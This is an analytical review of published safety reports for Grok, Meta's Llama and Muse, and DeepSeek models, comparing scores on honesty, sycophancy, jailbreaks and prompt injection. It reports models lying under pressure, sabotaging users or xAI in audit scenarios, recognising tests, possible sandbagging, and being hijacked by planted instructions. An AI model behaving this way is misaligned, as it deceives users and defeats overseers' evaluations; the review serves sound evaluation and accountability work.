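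Part of the improvement may be specific to the test. MASK pressures a model to present something false, and the extra line gives the model an instruction for that situation. If the model adds a reminder of the truth, the grader probably won't count the answer as a lie. The line might help much less in situations it doesn't cover.

The result makes it very hard to tell whether Grok 4 or Grok 4 Fast is more honest. Grok 4's dishonesty rate of 43% was measured with an honesty instruction in its prompt, and Grok 4 Fast's 47% was measured without one. As customers received them, the two models were about equally dishonest. With an instruction in both prompts, Grok 4 Fast lied about half as often as Grok 4. xAI writes that the instruction reduced lying in Grok 4 but doesn't give the score without it, so the two models can't be compared without instructions. The comparison with instructions is also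 imprecise, because their wording may have differed.

The prompt may also account for part of Grok Code Fast 1's bad score. Its fixed prompt includes a reminder of the safety policy, but the card mentions no instruction to be honest. The fairest comparison is therefore probably with the reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast under its deployed prompt, which scored 47%. The gap is still 25 percentage points.

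xAI contradicts itself about which prompt Grok 4 Fast had. In its description of the deception test, xAI claims to have implemented the honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast. In its results, it states that the deployed prompt contains no explicit instruction against deception. The second statement is likely to be right, since it is more specific and explains why xAI ran the experiment. The first closely matches a sentence in the Grok 4 card and looks like a leftover. (Elsewhere the card refers to "Grok 4 Code", apparently left over from the coding model's card.)

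xAI recommends that developers leave reasoning turned on and add an honesty instruction when truthfulness matters. The advice is useful, but many developers will never read it. xAI already adds a fixed safety prompt to Grok 4 Fast conversations through the API, so it could presumably have included the honesty instruction there.

### Grok 4.1 and the error in earlier refusal tests

xAI trained Grok 4.1 to be honest and not to agree with users' mistakes. The company says this reduced lying and sycophancy, but gives no scores from before the training. The released model did worse than Grok 4 on both. Its dishonesty rate was 49% with reasoning and 46% without, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

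The increase in sycophancy was much larger. The test uses factual questions that include a wrong suggestion, such as that the missing element in sodium bicarbonate might be nitrogen. Grok 4 scored 7%, while Grok 4.1 scored 19% with reasoning and 23% without. xAI introduced Grok 4.1 as a model with more natural and fluid dialogue. Training for agreeable conversation might have made it more likely to accept a user's error, though the card contains no evidence on the cause.

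The effect of reasoning also changed, so a customer could not have relied on Grok 4 Fast's results to predict whether reasoning would make Grok 4.1 safer. Turning reasoning on improved every score in the table for Grok 4 Fast, but only the sycophancy score for Grok 4.1. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 complied with 14% of harmful agent tasks, compared with 4% for the non-reasoning version. Planted instructions succeeded 5% of the time against the reasoning version and 1% against the other.

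xAI also admits to a mistake in its earlier refusal tests. While evaluating Grok 4.1, it found that the results in previous cards covered only English prompts. In the Grok 4 card it had described a test in six languages, and it reused that test for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. The scores of 0.00 for these models therefore provide no evidence about requests in Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic or Russian. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests with reasoning and 5% without.

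Those figures don't establish that Grok 4.1 was worse than its predecessors, which could have had the same weakness in other languages without the test detecting it. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the error, but it did so in the card for a different model. The Grok 4 card, last updated in August 2025, still has the description of six languages and no correction.

The Grok 4.1 card also reports that the reasoning version answered 7% of plain harmful requests but only 2% of those with a jailbreak. The jailbreak figure is probably lower because xAI changed what the test measures. xAI now describes it as measuring whether an attack makes the model answer requests it would previously have refused, so requests that the model answers anyway may not count. If so, adding a jailbreak raises the total number of harmful answers, even though the table appears to show a fall.

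The card also contains a test of the input filter, which blocks requests for restricted biological and chemical knowledge before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of direct biology requests and none of the chemistry ones. When the requests included a prompt injection, text designed to manipulate the filter, it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry ones. This is one of the few places where xAI measures a safeguard separately from the model.

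### Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode and alignment audit

xAI reports refusals, sycophancy and overconfidence for both the single-agent and multi-agent modes of Grok 4.20, and most of the scores are close. The largest difference is in overconfidence, measured as the gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy on very hard questions. The error was 19% for the single agent and 26% for the group, both much better than Grok 4's 58%.

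The multi-agent cells for MASK, AgentHarm and AgentDojo are blank. xAI explains only the MASK omission, saying that the test has to override the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions each subagent needs to do its part. That is a good technical reason, but it leaves the multi-agent version's honesty unmeasured. The same problem might affect AgentHarm and AgentDojo, though xAI doesn't say so.

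A group of agents could easily perform differently from a single agent on these tests. Several agents reading different web pages have more chances to encounter a planted instruction, and a hijacked agent could pass it to the others. But an agent that checks the others' work might notice the attack. xAI's dual-use tests also cover only the single agent, so the card doesn't show whether the group is better at hacking or biology than one agent.

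The single agent's scores make these omissions more serious. Planted instructions succeeded against it 33% of the time, up from 5% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning, and it complied with 30% of harmful agent tasks, up from 14%. xAI doesn't discuss either increase, and it leaves out the column for an earlier model that it includes in most of the card's other comparisons. It writes that safety training greatly improved robustness, repeating a sentence from the Grok 4.1 card. A change in the test set-up could explain part of the rise, but xAI doesn't mention one.

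Other passages seem to come from the earlier card too. xAI writes that Grok 4.20 performs worse than humans on a test of genetic cloning problems, but it reports scores of 67% for the model and 60% for humans. It also claims that its input filter blocks almost all direct requests for restricted knowledge, but gives no filter results for this model. Where the text and numbers in these cards conflict, the numbers are probably more reliable.

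The most valuable addition is an automated alignment audit, run with a tool that xAI built from Anthropic's Petri 2.0. The tool expands short handwritten scenarios into detailed situations that pressure a model to misbehave. xAI reports how often each kind of bad behaviour occurred in Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and single-agent Grok 4.20. If all three went through the same version of the audit, this is the cleanest comparison between Grok models in any of the cards.

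In chat scenarios, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 14% of the time, compared with 19% for Grok 4 and 33% for Grok 4.1. But when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20's rate rose to 32%, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes this to the model obeying system prompts more. The simpler refusal test did not reveal this problem, because jailbreaks placed in the system prompt succeeded 0% of the time in that test. The difference matters for businesses that use the API, because they can write their own system prompts.

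Almost five months after Grok 4.1's release, the audit also reported results from two tests that were missing from that model's card. Besides cooperating with misuse most often in chat, Grok 4.1 endorsed users' persistent delusions in 8% of the relevant scenarios, against 4% for Grok 4 and 2% for Grok 4.20.

The audit also tested for sabotage. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of these scenarios and against xAI in 4%, down from 23% and 12% for Grok 4. xAI describes cases in which the model had wide powers and saw evidence of extreme wrongdoing, such as the deliberate flooding of a village. Many people might approve of sabotage in such cases, so the rates don't necessarily measure malice.

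Grok 4.20 mentioned in 9% of the audits that it might be in a test. xAI acknowledges that a model could suspect this without mentioning it, in which case it might behave worse with real users. The company doesn't publish the number of scenarios, so small differences between models deserve little weight. Outside evaluators also looked for deception and scheming, but the card doesn't include their findings.

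### What changed in the Grok 4.5 and 4.6 cards

The next two cards are longer and focus on different things. SpaceXAI says the main purpose of the Grok 4.6 card, the newest one found, is to describe what the model can do. About 21 pages cover coding, office work, engineering, AI research and search, and 11 cover safety, including tests of hacking and biology skill. Neither card has results for AgentHarm or AgentDojo, or an alignment audit like Grok 4.20's.

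The most important result missing from the new cards is the AgentDojo score. SpaceXAI supplies Grok 4.5 and 4.6 through Grok Build and Cursor, where an agent regularly reads files written by other people. The last score in the series was 33%, and a customer can't tell whether either model improved on it. The new cards do include jailbreak tests, but SpaceXAI says the Grok 4.5 attacks came through the user or system message, so those attacks don't include instructions planted in a document. The company may have run AgentDojo without publishing the result.

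xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) describes careful measurement of models' propensities for deception and sycophancy, and continuing work on more realistic tests. Grok 4.20's audit was a step in that direction. The later cards still have a deception score and a sycophancy score, so they fit the first part of that description, but they contain nothing comparable to the audit.

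The reported lying rate fell from 27% for Grok 4.20 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5, but a change in the test could account for most of the drop. SpaceXAI replaced MASK with MASK-Rectified, which uses a derived dataset and doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This exemption is sensible in that an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But MASK often pressures a model to lie by giving it a role, so the exemption could exclude many of the answers that the original grading was meant to catch.

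SpaceXAI didn't publish Grok 4.5's score under the old grading or Grok 4.20's under the new one, either of which would have shown how much the model improved. Grok 4.20's score also may not be comparable with Grok 4's. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on a "modified version" of MASK without describing the modification, then compared the result with 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as in the original card. If xAI didn't retest Grok 4, some of the apparent gain in honesty may come from the modification.

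Grok 4.5 and 4.6 can at least be compared with each other, because SpaceXAI reports both under the new grading. The extra training that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6 had mixed effects:

| Test (lower is better) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures on self-harm prompts | 0.50% | 0.84% |
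| MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Unsupported claims in factual answers | 0.98% | 1.7% |

SpaceXAI concludes that Grok 4.6 "generally refuses more reliably", which is true of the general refusal tests it refers to. But StrongREJECT attacks succeeded more often than before, and the model's lying rate nearly tripled, though from a very low base. Without margins of error, it's unclear which of these changes are real. Anyone relying on Grok 4.5's results would have missed them all, even though the two models are closely related.

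The Grok 4.6 card also drops two of the more informative tests from the previous card, FalseClaimBench and a test of "epistemic bias" on which Grok 4.5 had a bias rate of 20.4%. That rate isn't comparable with the earlier scores of 0.36 and 0.79, because the test counts opinions expressed where the model should stay neutral as well as slanted framing. SpaceXAI still lists neutrality as a subject of the Grok 4.6 behaviour section, but the section includes no test of it.

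Corrections make the newer cards harder to rely on. SpaceXAI's changelog for Grok 4.6 lists the tests whose results it corrected but not the old values, so a reader with only the revised edition can't tell whether the lying rate went up or down. One listed test is "LAB", which is most likely a legal benchmark that the card abbreviates that way, but could be the biology test LAB-Bench.

In the first edition of the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI wrote that it had measured the model's knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry with safeguards on. In the revised edition, SpaceXAI states that it ran the tests without safeguards, yet the two scores are still 90.9% and 87.3%. The first description was probably a mistake. If it was correct, the scores might understate what the model knows. This matters for safety because the scores are part of SpaceXAI's case that Grok 4.5 falls below its risk threshold.

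Another correction changed how Grok 4.5 compared with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The first edition gave Grok 80.4% and Opus 0.0%, because Opus had refused the tasks. The revised edition uses Anthropic's own result for Opus without safeguards, 78.1%. Most of the gap in the first edition therefore came from Opus's refusals rather than a difference in capability.

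SpaceXAI offers Grok 4.6 at a reasoning effort level called "xhigh", and several of the capability results in the model's card come from that setting. The safety results that state an effort level all use the lower "high" setting. Grok 4.6's most capable mode therefore has published scores for coding and circuit design, but none for lying, jailbreaks or refusals.

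## How does Meta document its model sizes and reasoning modes?

Meta published one model card for each generation of its Llama models, covering every size. When it replaced Llama with a new family, Muse, in April 2026, it began publishing long safety reports, including a separate one for a multi-agent mode. Those reports run to July 2026, and safety results for the versions released since then are missing or unconfirmed.

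### Llama: one card for several sizes

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The shared model card lists ordinary benchmark scores for each size, but Meta ran some of the most important risk tests only on the largest model. The Llama 3 paper describes one study in which 62 volunteers from Meta's staff attempted simulated hacking tasks with help from the 405B model. The model gave them no significant advantage over using the internet alone.

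Testing only the largest model makes more sense for dangerous knowledge than for refusals. Meta reports in the same paper that the 8B model needed a larger share of safety examples in its training than the 70B model did to reach similar safety.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 as two models, Scout and Maverick. Both use 17 billion parameters for each token, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion. They share a model card, in which Meta describes its safety work on chemical and biological weapons, child safety and hacking but doesn't give separate scores for the two models.

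Meta also announced a third model, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters and was still in training. Meta used it as a teacher for Maverick. Meta published some benchmark scores for Behemoth but no model card or weights. Withholding the model limited the direct risk, but it also left Maverick's users with no safety information about the model used to train it.

### The Maverick that topped a leaderboard

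On the day it released Llama 4, Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. That put Maverick second on the leaderboard. However, the score came from an "experimental chat version" whose weights differed from the ones Meta had released. Its answers tended to be longer and chattier, with many emojis.

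Meta had disclosed the difference, but not prominently. The announcement used the word "experimental", and a note to a chart described the model as "optimized for conversationality". Meta didn't explain how it had trained this version. LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and published over 2,000 of the comparisons. The released Maverick ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

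A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with many custom variants and that developers could now customise the open version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained on test sets. Neither explained why Meta had advertised the released model with a score from a different one.

The episode concerned popularity rather than safety, but the same substitution could mislead people about a model's refusals or honesty. Training a model to please voters could easily change how often it flatters them. Nobody could have inferred the released model's behaviour from tests of the experimental one alone.

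### When Meta published its report on Muse Spark

Muse Spark, the first Muse model, was also a move away from open weights, as *Life After Llama* describes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced the model on 8 April, and its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is dated 28 April. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers the multi-agent mode, is dated 3 June, a date sometimes mistakenly given for the earlier report.

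On launch day, the public had only a summary. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model had been extensively evaluated before deployment. Meta promised that its new reports would include results, the reasons for its deployment decisions and "where our evaluations fell short". Its promise to test models before releasing them doesn't oblige it to publish the results by then.

Even earlier, Meta gave a small percentage of users access to early checkpoints, after preliminary risk assessments and with chemical and biological safeguards already on. The gap between first access and publication is therefore longer than 20 days, but Meta doesn't say when this early access started.

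### What Meta tested, with and without safeguards

The report covers three areas where Meta thinks a model could contribute to a catastrophe: chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of human control over AI. It also has results for jailbreaks, honesty, sycophancy and other behaviour. For ordinary content safety, Meta describes its method but gives no figures.

Meta tested up to four versions. "Muse Spark" is the released model without the product's system prompt or filters. A "helpful-only" version, which never had alignment training, shows what the model can do when it rarely refuses. Meta AI Instant and Meta AI Thinking are the two modes that customers use, with all their safeguards. Meta describes what it tested much more clearly than xAI does in most Grok cards.

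The most worrying results came from the helpful-only version. Experts wrote 44 tasks that would normally hinder someone attempting a chemical or biological attack. Meta scored the model's answers and counted those that earned half the points as at least "possibly enabling". The model reached that level on 10 of 15 chemical tasks, 8 of 16 biological tasks and 12 of 13 operational tasks, such as planning. The model had no tools, so Meta treats these results as a lower bound.

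Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out Muse Spark contributing substantially to an attack, and classed the model as "high risk" before safeguards. An unnamed open-weight model did almost as well on the chemical tasks and slightly better on the biological ones. That reduces the extra danger from Muse Spark, because an attacker could use the other model instead, but the overall situation is still worrying.

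With safeguards on, Meta AI refused 98.0% of harmful biology requests in a test called BioTIER and 99.4% of harmful chemistry requests. These percentages measure how often the model declines to answer, while the earlier ones measure how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Meta didn't rerun the 44 tasks with safeguards on, so its case depends on the refusal tests covering the same dangers.

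The hacking results allow a more direct comparison. The table includes some April results from Meta's Contemplating report. Lower is better in every row, and a dash means no score is given for that mode.

| Test | Muse Spark alone | Meta AI Instant | Meta AI Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for harmful hacking answered | 1.5% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Requests to manipulate a victim answered | 68.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
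| Legitimate security questions refused | 11.0% | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| Legitimate security tasks for agents refused | 4.3% | 34.7% | 27.2% |
| Sycophancy | 62.9% | – | 50.1% |

The safeguards almost eliminated Meta AI's help with manipulating people, but they also made it refuse many more legitimate security questions. Instant mode refused nearly twice as many legitimate questions as Thinking mode and answered fewer harmful ones, a difference that a single score for "Meta AI" would have hidden.

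### The decision to launch

Meta decided that the safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" and released Muse Spark inside Meta AI. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk were the key decision-makers on the risk classification. A narrow release, in which users could not download the weights or use the model through an API, required their approval.

That narrow release let Meta discount some bad results. Muse Spark complied with 26.0% of harmful agent tasks in AgentHarm, compared with 8.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Planted instructions hijacked it 11.7% of the time in AgentDojo, compared with 0.2% for Opus. In scenarios designed to elicit harmful acts from agents, it carried them out 47.7% of the time, while Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 never did. Meta argues that most of these attacks need tools that Meta AI didn't offer at the time. That argument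 is reasonable as long as the product stays the same, and Meta promised additional reports for different versions or substantially different uses that might carry distinct risks.

Another problem is that the model often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found the highest rate of this awareness it had observed. In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found that the awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which influenced the launch decision. The scores from public honesty and alignment tests may therefore make the model look somewhat better than it is, but the chemical and biological results are probably less affected.

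### Muse Spark Contemplating: a separate report for a mode

Contemplating mode has several agents work on a question in parallel and uses much more computation to answer it. Meta built it on Muse Spark and published a separate 29-page report on it on 3 June. The date users first got the mode is unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether the report was late.

Meta repeated the tests it expected more reasoning to affect in a chat window. These covered biology, chemistry and hacking knowledge, refusals in several languages, a fixed set of jailbreaks, social engineering, lying under pressure, and deliberately doing badly on tests. The table shows the main changes.

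| Test | Muse Spark | Contemplating | Better for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens (HPCT) | 55.7% | 60.9% | Lower |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (VCT) | 49.7% | 51.9% | Lower |
| Troubleshooting molecular biology (MBCT) | 54.4% | 52.0% | Lower |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 87.3% | 93.7% | Lower |
| Hazardous hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | 89.8% | 91.1% | Lower |
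| Harmful biology requests refused (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 95.4% | Higher |
| Harmful chemistry requests refused | 99.4% | 99.8% | Higher |
| Hacking requests answered under at least one jailbreak | 9.0% | 7.2% | Lower |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 82.5% | Higher |

Most knowledge scores rose a little. HPCT has only 100 questions, so chance could explain its increase. The share of harmful biology requests that got past the refusals more than doubled, from 2.0% to 4.6%. Meta still calls the mode's refusals "state-of-the-art", although the mode now only ties with Claude Opus 4.6 on this test.

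Meta also highlights a 20% fall in successful hacking jailbreaks, from 9.0% to 7.2%, but the margins of error for the two rates overlap. Attacks that planted misleading context worked less often, while attacks that gave the model a persona succeeded 6.3% of the time, up from 3.5%.

The fall in honesty on MASK is the largest change for the worse, and with about a thousand questions it is unlikely to be chance. Meta suggests that the product's system prompt may have caused it, since it tested Muse Spark without that prompt but tested Contemplating as part of Meta AI. Meta doesn't report running MASK on Meta AI Thinking, which would have helped to separate the prompt's effect from the mode's. It did publish an honesty score for a multi-agent mode, while xAI left the equivalent score for Grok 4.20 blank.

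### What Meta carried over from Muse Spark

For Contemplating, Meta didn't repeat the 44 attack-related tasks, the agent tests in biology and hacking, or the tests of whether the model could evade monitoring. It also left out AgentHarm, AgentDojo, and the tests for sycophancy, awareness of being tested, and refusal of legitimate requests. The missing refusal results matter to ordinary users because Instant and Thinking differed so much on them. Readers of the Contemplating report couldn't tell if the mode refused a third of legitimate security questions.

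Meta argued for keeping the same risk level in biology and chemistry because Muse Spark was already "high risk" without safeguards, the new mode was only slightly more knowledgeable, and the safeguards still worked. The refusal results mostly support the claim about safeguards, since even the most successful of the five standard attacks on BioTIER left the refusal rate at 91.8%. But Meta hadn't yet tried attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which a determined person would use.

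In hacking, Meta relied mainly on the chat window, where the model can't run commands on a user's computer. It checked this assumption on some of its hardest hacking challenges by comparing repeated independent attempts by Muse Spark with a parallel set-up similar to Contemplating. The repeated attempts succeeded more often at every budget tested, from $10 to $500 per challenge.

Meta's experiment is good evidence that the parallel set-up isn't an especially efficient way to hack, because an attacker with a fixed budget would do better by running ordinary Muse Spark repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show what the group could do with a larger budget than Muse Spark had. Meta doesn't give the success rates or the number of challenges, so outsiders can't judge how close the two methods were.

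The test for deliberately poor performance, often called sandbagging, was less conclusive. Meta told the model that it might be discontinued, to see whether it would hide what it knew. On the pathogen test, refusals rose from 2.1% to 55.9%. Accuracy on the questions it answered didn't fall, and its visible reasoning suggested that it had mistaken the threat for a jailbreak. Meta acknowledges that refusing and hiding knowledge are hard to tell apart from outside. Meta had tested Muse Spark for sandbagging with the helpful-only version, which mostly avoids this problem, but it didn't do so for Contemplating.

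At baseline, Contemplating refused about 1–2% of the multiple-choice questions in the three biology tests. When Meta had earlier given Meta AI many of the same virology and pathogen questions in free-response form, Meta AI refused 86.7% of the virology questions and 94.3% of the pathogen questions that experts had marked as dangerous. Requests for an explanation may trigger the safeguards much more often than lists of options do. That could be sensible, since picking an option gives an attacker less help, but it means that a refusal rate depends on the format of the questions as well as their subject.

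(There is also a labelling error. In April, Meta attributed refusal rates of 13.3% in biology and 66.1% in chemistry to DeepSeek-R1. In June it gave the same figures for DeepSeek V3, a different model. Neither report should be used to compare those two.)

Meta made a reasonable case that Contemplating was safe enough for the product it was in. The case doesn't extend to an API version with tools, and Meta doesn't claim that it does. The report combines new results with reused ones, and its main strength is that a reader can usually see which are new and why Meta reused the others.

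### Muse Spark 1.1 and the move to an API

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the same day as Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. This time there was no 20-day gap after launch, though a small group of outside users had the model earlier.

The new version replaced the original in Meta AI and was also available through an API, where developers could connect it to tools and write their own instructions. Meta therefore assessed the API as the riskiest setting and assumed that Meta AI would be no riskier. Meta reran many of the agent tests, including several that it had treated as a baseline in April.

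The most important change was in hacking. The success rate rose from 65.4% to 92.9% on CyBench and from 43.5% to 59.0% on CyberGym. Meta could no longer rule out "high risk" in this area without safeguards, though it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" with them. Three months earlier, it had called the gap between the model and the danger threshold substantial. A customer who assumed version 1.1 was a minor update and relied on the April assessment would have missed the change.

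Resistance to misuse improved at the same time. The next table shows both versions' scores from the July report. Lower scores are better, except on MASK.

| Test | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT v2 (jailbreaks) | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo (hijacking) | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Harmful acts by a tempted agent | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Sycophancy | 57.9% | 49.2% |
| MASK (honesty) | 89.1% | 95.7% |

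These gains are large and relate to weaknesses that Meta could set aside in April because Meta AI lacked the necessary tools. The model's awareness of tests calls for some caution, since most of these benchmarks or their methods are public.

Some of the scores for version 1.0 had changed since the April report. In April, its StrongREJECT score was 44.6% against attackers that adapted over several turns, and its sycophancy score was 62.9%. Its average on a set of computational biology tasks fell from 46.2% in April to 39.2% in the new report. Meta was right to put both versions side by side in one report, because comparing the April figures for version 1.0 with the new ones for version 1.1 would exaggerate the improvement on the first two tests and understate the gain in biology.

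The July report is less detailed about modes. Meta defines three configurations: the model alone, a helpful-only version, and a "System" version with the safeguards used in the API and Meta AI. It no longer lists Instant and Thinking as separate configurations, and it doesn't list Contemplating. If Meta kept Contemplating and ran it on the new model, the June results describe a combination of model and mode that users no longer had.

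### From Muse Spark 1.2 to Muse Ember

Meta released new versions quickly after July. As in the Grok table, "unresolved" marks versions that had no dedicated search.

| Version | Release | Safety document | Level of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | Shared (Instant and Thinking) |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Unconfirmed | 3 June 2026 | Own, partly inherited |
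| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | Own |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | None found in one search | No published assessment found |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September 2026 | Evaluation report, safety content unconfirmed | Unresolved |
| Muse Spark 1.3, max reasoning | After 2 September 2026 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
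| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 15 October 2026 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| Muse Ember | 9 November 2026 | Unresolved | Unresolved |

Muse Spark 1.2 appears to be the clearest gap in Meta's documentation, because the search found no report for it. The search could have missed one, though, especially as Meta published a report for version 1.1. *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's description of the model as a coding-focused update with far more training on coding tasks. Meta trained it together with Muse Code, its coding agent. Meta already couldn't rule out "high risk" in hacking for version 1.1, so new hacking results would be especially useful for this update.

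Meta also seems to have published an evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.3, the version after 1.1. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) lists a Meta evaluation report among its sources but uses it only for capability scores. Whether that report also includes safety results, as the one for 1.1 does, remains to be checked.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that the "max reasoning" version of Muse Spark 1.3, its strongest setting, would come after additional safety testing. Meta therefore treated this setting as needing its own safety decision, as it had with Contemplating, which is more careful than assuming that one set of results covers every setting.

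But Meta advertised the new model with results from the setting it was holding back. Tenten points out that the headline score, 75.4% on a software engineering test, came from a max run. Developers couldn't use that setting on launch day. The case is milder than Maverick's because Meta labelled the results "max" and planned to release the setting. Meta's *Muse Spark* product page later presented version 1.3 "with max reasoning", which suggests that the testing had finished, but the date and the results are unconfirmed.

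The open-weight versions need separate assessments more than any of the others. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes Muse Glimmer as a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. Meta's April assessment of Muse Spark can't replace one of Glimmer because it left out attacks that retrain the model. Meta excluded them because users had no access to the weights, but anyone who downloads Glimmer does, and can also run it without Meta AI's filters. Without those filters, Muse Spark helped with 68.8% of the requests to manipulate a victim.

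Muse Spark Open is a much larger open model, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), an Arabic news report, cites SiliconANGLE for the claim that Meta built the model from Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training for use outside its own services. If so, any results for 1.2 wouldn't fully describe the open model. The most important measure is how well the safety training survives an attempt to remove it, but no figure for that has been confirmed.

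On the same day, Meta released its new flagships. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, developers could use Wonder through the API and Muse Code, while Wonder Full was available to Muse Code subscribers. Meta calls them its most capable models, so under its own approach they should have its most thorough safety report. Because the two models are offered to different customers, it is also important to know which one Meta tested.

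Muse Ember, the smallest Muse model, came out less than a month later. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for repetitive agent work such as calling tools and reading long documents. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Meta trained Ember with Muse Wonder Full, so it may be a distilled model. Meta intends Wonder to plan the work and Ember to carry it out.

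Relying on the flagship's results is risky in this arrangement. Ember would read most of the untrusted documents, so its resistance to planted instructions matters most. Meta would also need to test the two models together, as with any multi-agent system.

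## What does DeepSeek publish about each release?

DeepSeek's most detailed confirmed safety results are for two older models, the reasoning model R1 and the related model V3. They appear in a safety report in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on R1 in the journal *Nature*. The report was published nearly eight months after R1 came out. For V4, released in April 2026, DeepSeek published a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and a short model card, neither of which reports a safety test.

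### The releases and their documents

V3 came out in December 2024 as a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model and released it in January 2025, along with R1-Zero, a related experimental model, and six smaller distilled models.

In the table, "unresolved" means that the safety content of DeepSeek's own documents is unconfirmed.

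| Version | Release | Main documents | Safety results |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | Technical report; R1 supplement | Shared assessment, in the R1 supplement |
| R1 | January 2025 | Preprint; *Nature* paper and supplement, 17 September 2025 | Shared assessment, in the supplement |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | Same as R1 | None in the supplement's safety report |
| Six R1 distilled models | January 2025 | Same as R1 | None in the supplement's safety report |
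| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Unresolved | Unresolved |
| V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | Technical report | Unresolved |
| V4-Pro and V4-Flash (previews) | 24 April 2026 | Technical report; model card | No published assessment found in either document |
| V4-Flash-0731 | 30 July 2026 | DeepSeek's download page | Unresolved |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August 2026 | DeepSeek's download page | Unresolved |
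| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | Technical report | Unresolved |

The unresolved models from 2025 matter because they replaced the ones DeepSeek is known to have tested. By the time the *Nature* paper came out, DeepSeek had already updated R1 (R1-0528, named for its date, 28 May) and released V3.1, so the results described a model that many DeepSeek users no longer used. If the documents for V3.1 and V3.2 contain no safety tests, R1 would be the last DeepSeek flagship with published safety results until at least the summer of 2026.

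DeepSeek calls Speciale a model in the caption of a chart of performance by reasoning effort, but it is easy to mistake for a setting of V3.2 because the chart plots it alongside the ordinary modes of DeepSeek's models. Any results for V3.2 wouldn't automatically apply to Speciale.

### When and how DeepSeek tested R1

The preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is dated 22 January 2025, 238 days before the *Nature* paper. The longest measured gap for a Grok card was 42 days. The 238-day delay applies to the detailed safety results. The preprint may have included some safety information, but how much is unconfirmed.

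DeepSeek must have run at least some of these tests after releasing R1. It collected some of the scores in April 2025 from HELM, an independent evaluation site, and the models it compared with R1 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer. DeepSeek may have run other tests before the release, but it didn't base its decision to release R1 on the published figures.

Peer review seems to have improved the documentation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, called the paper "a very welcome precedent" and argued that a system's risks are very hard to judge when developers don't share this kind of information.

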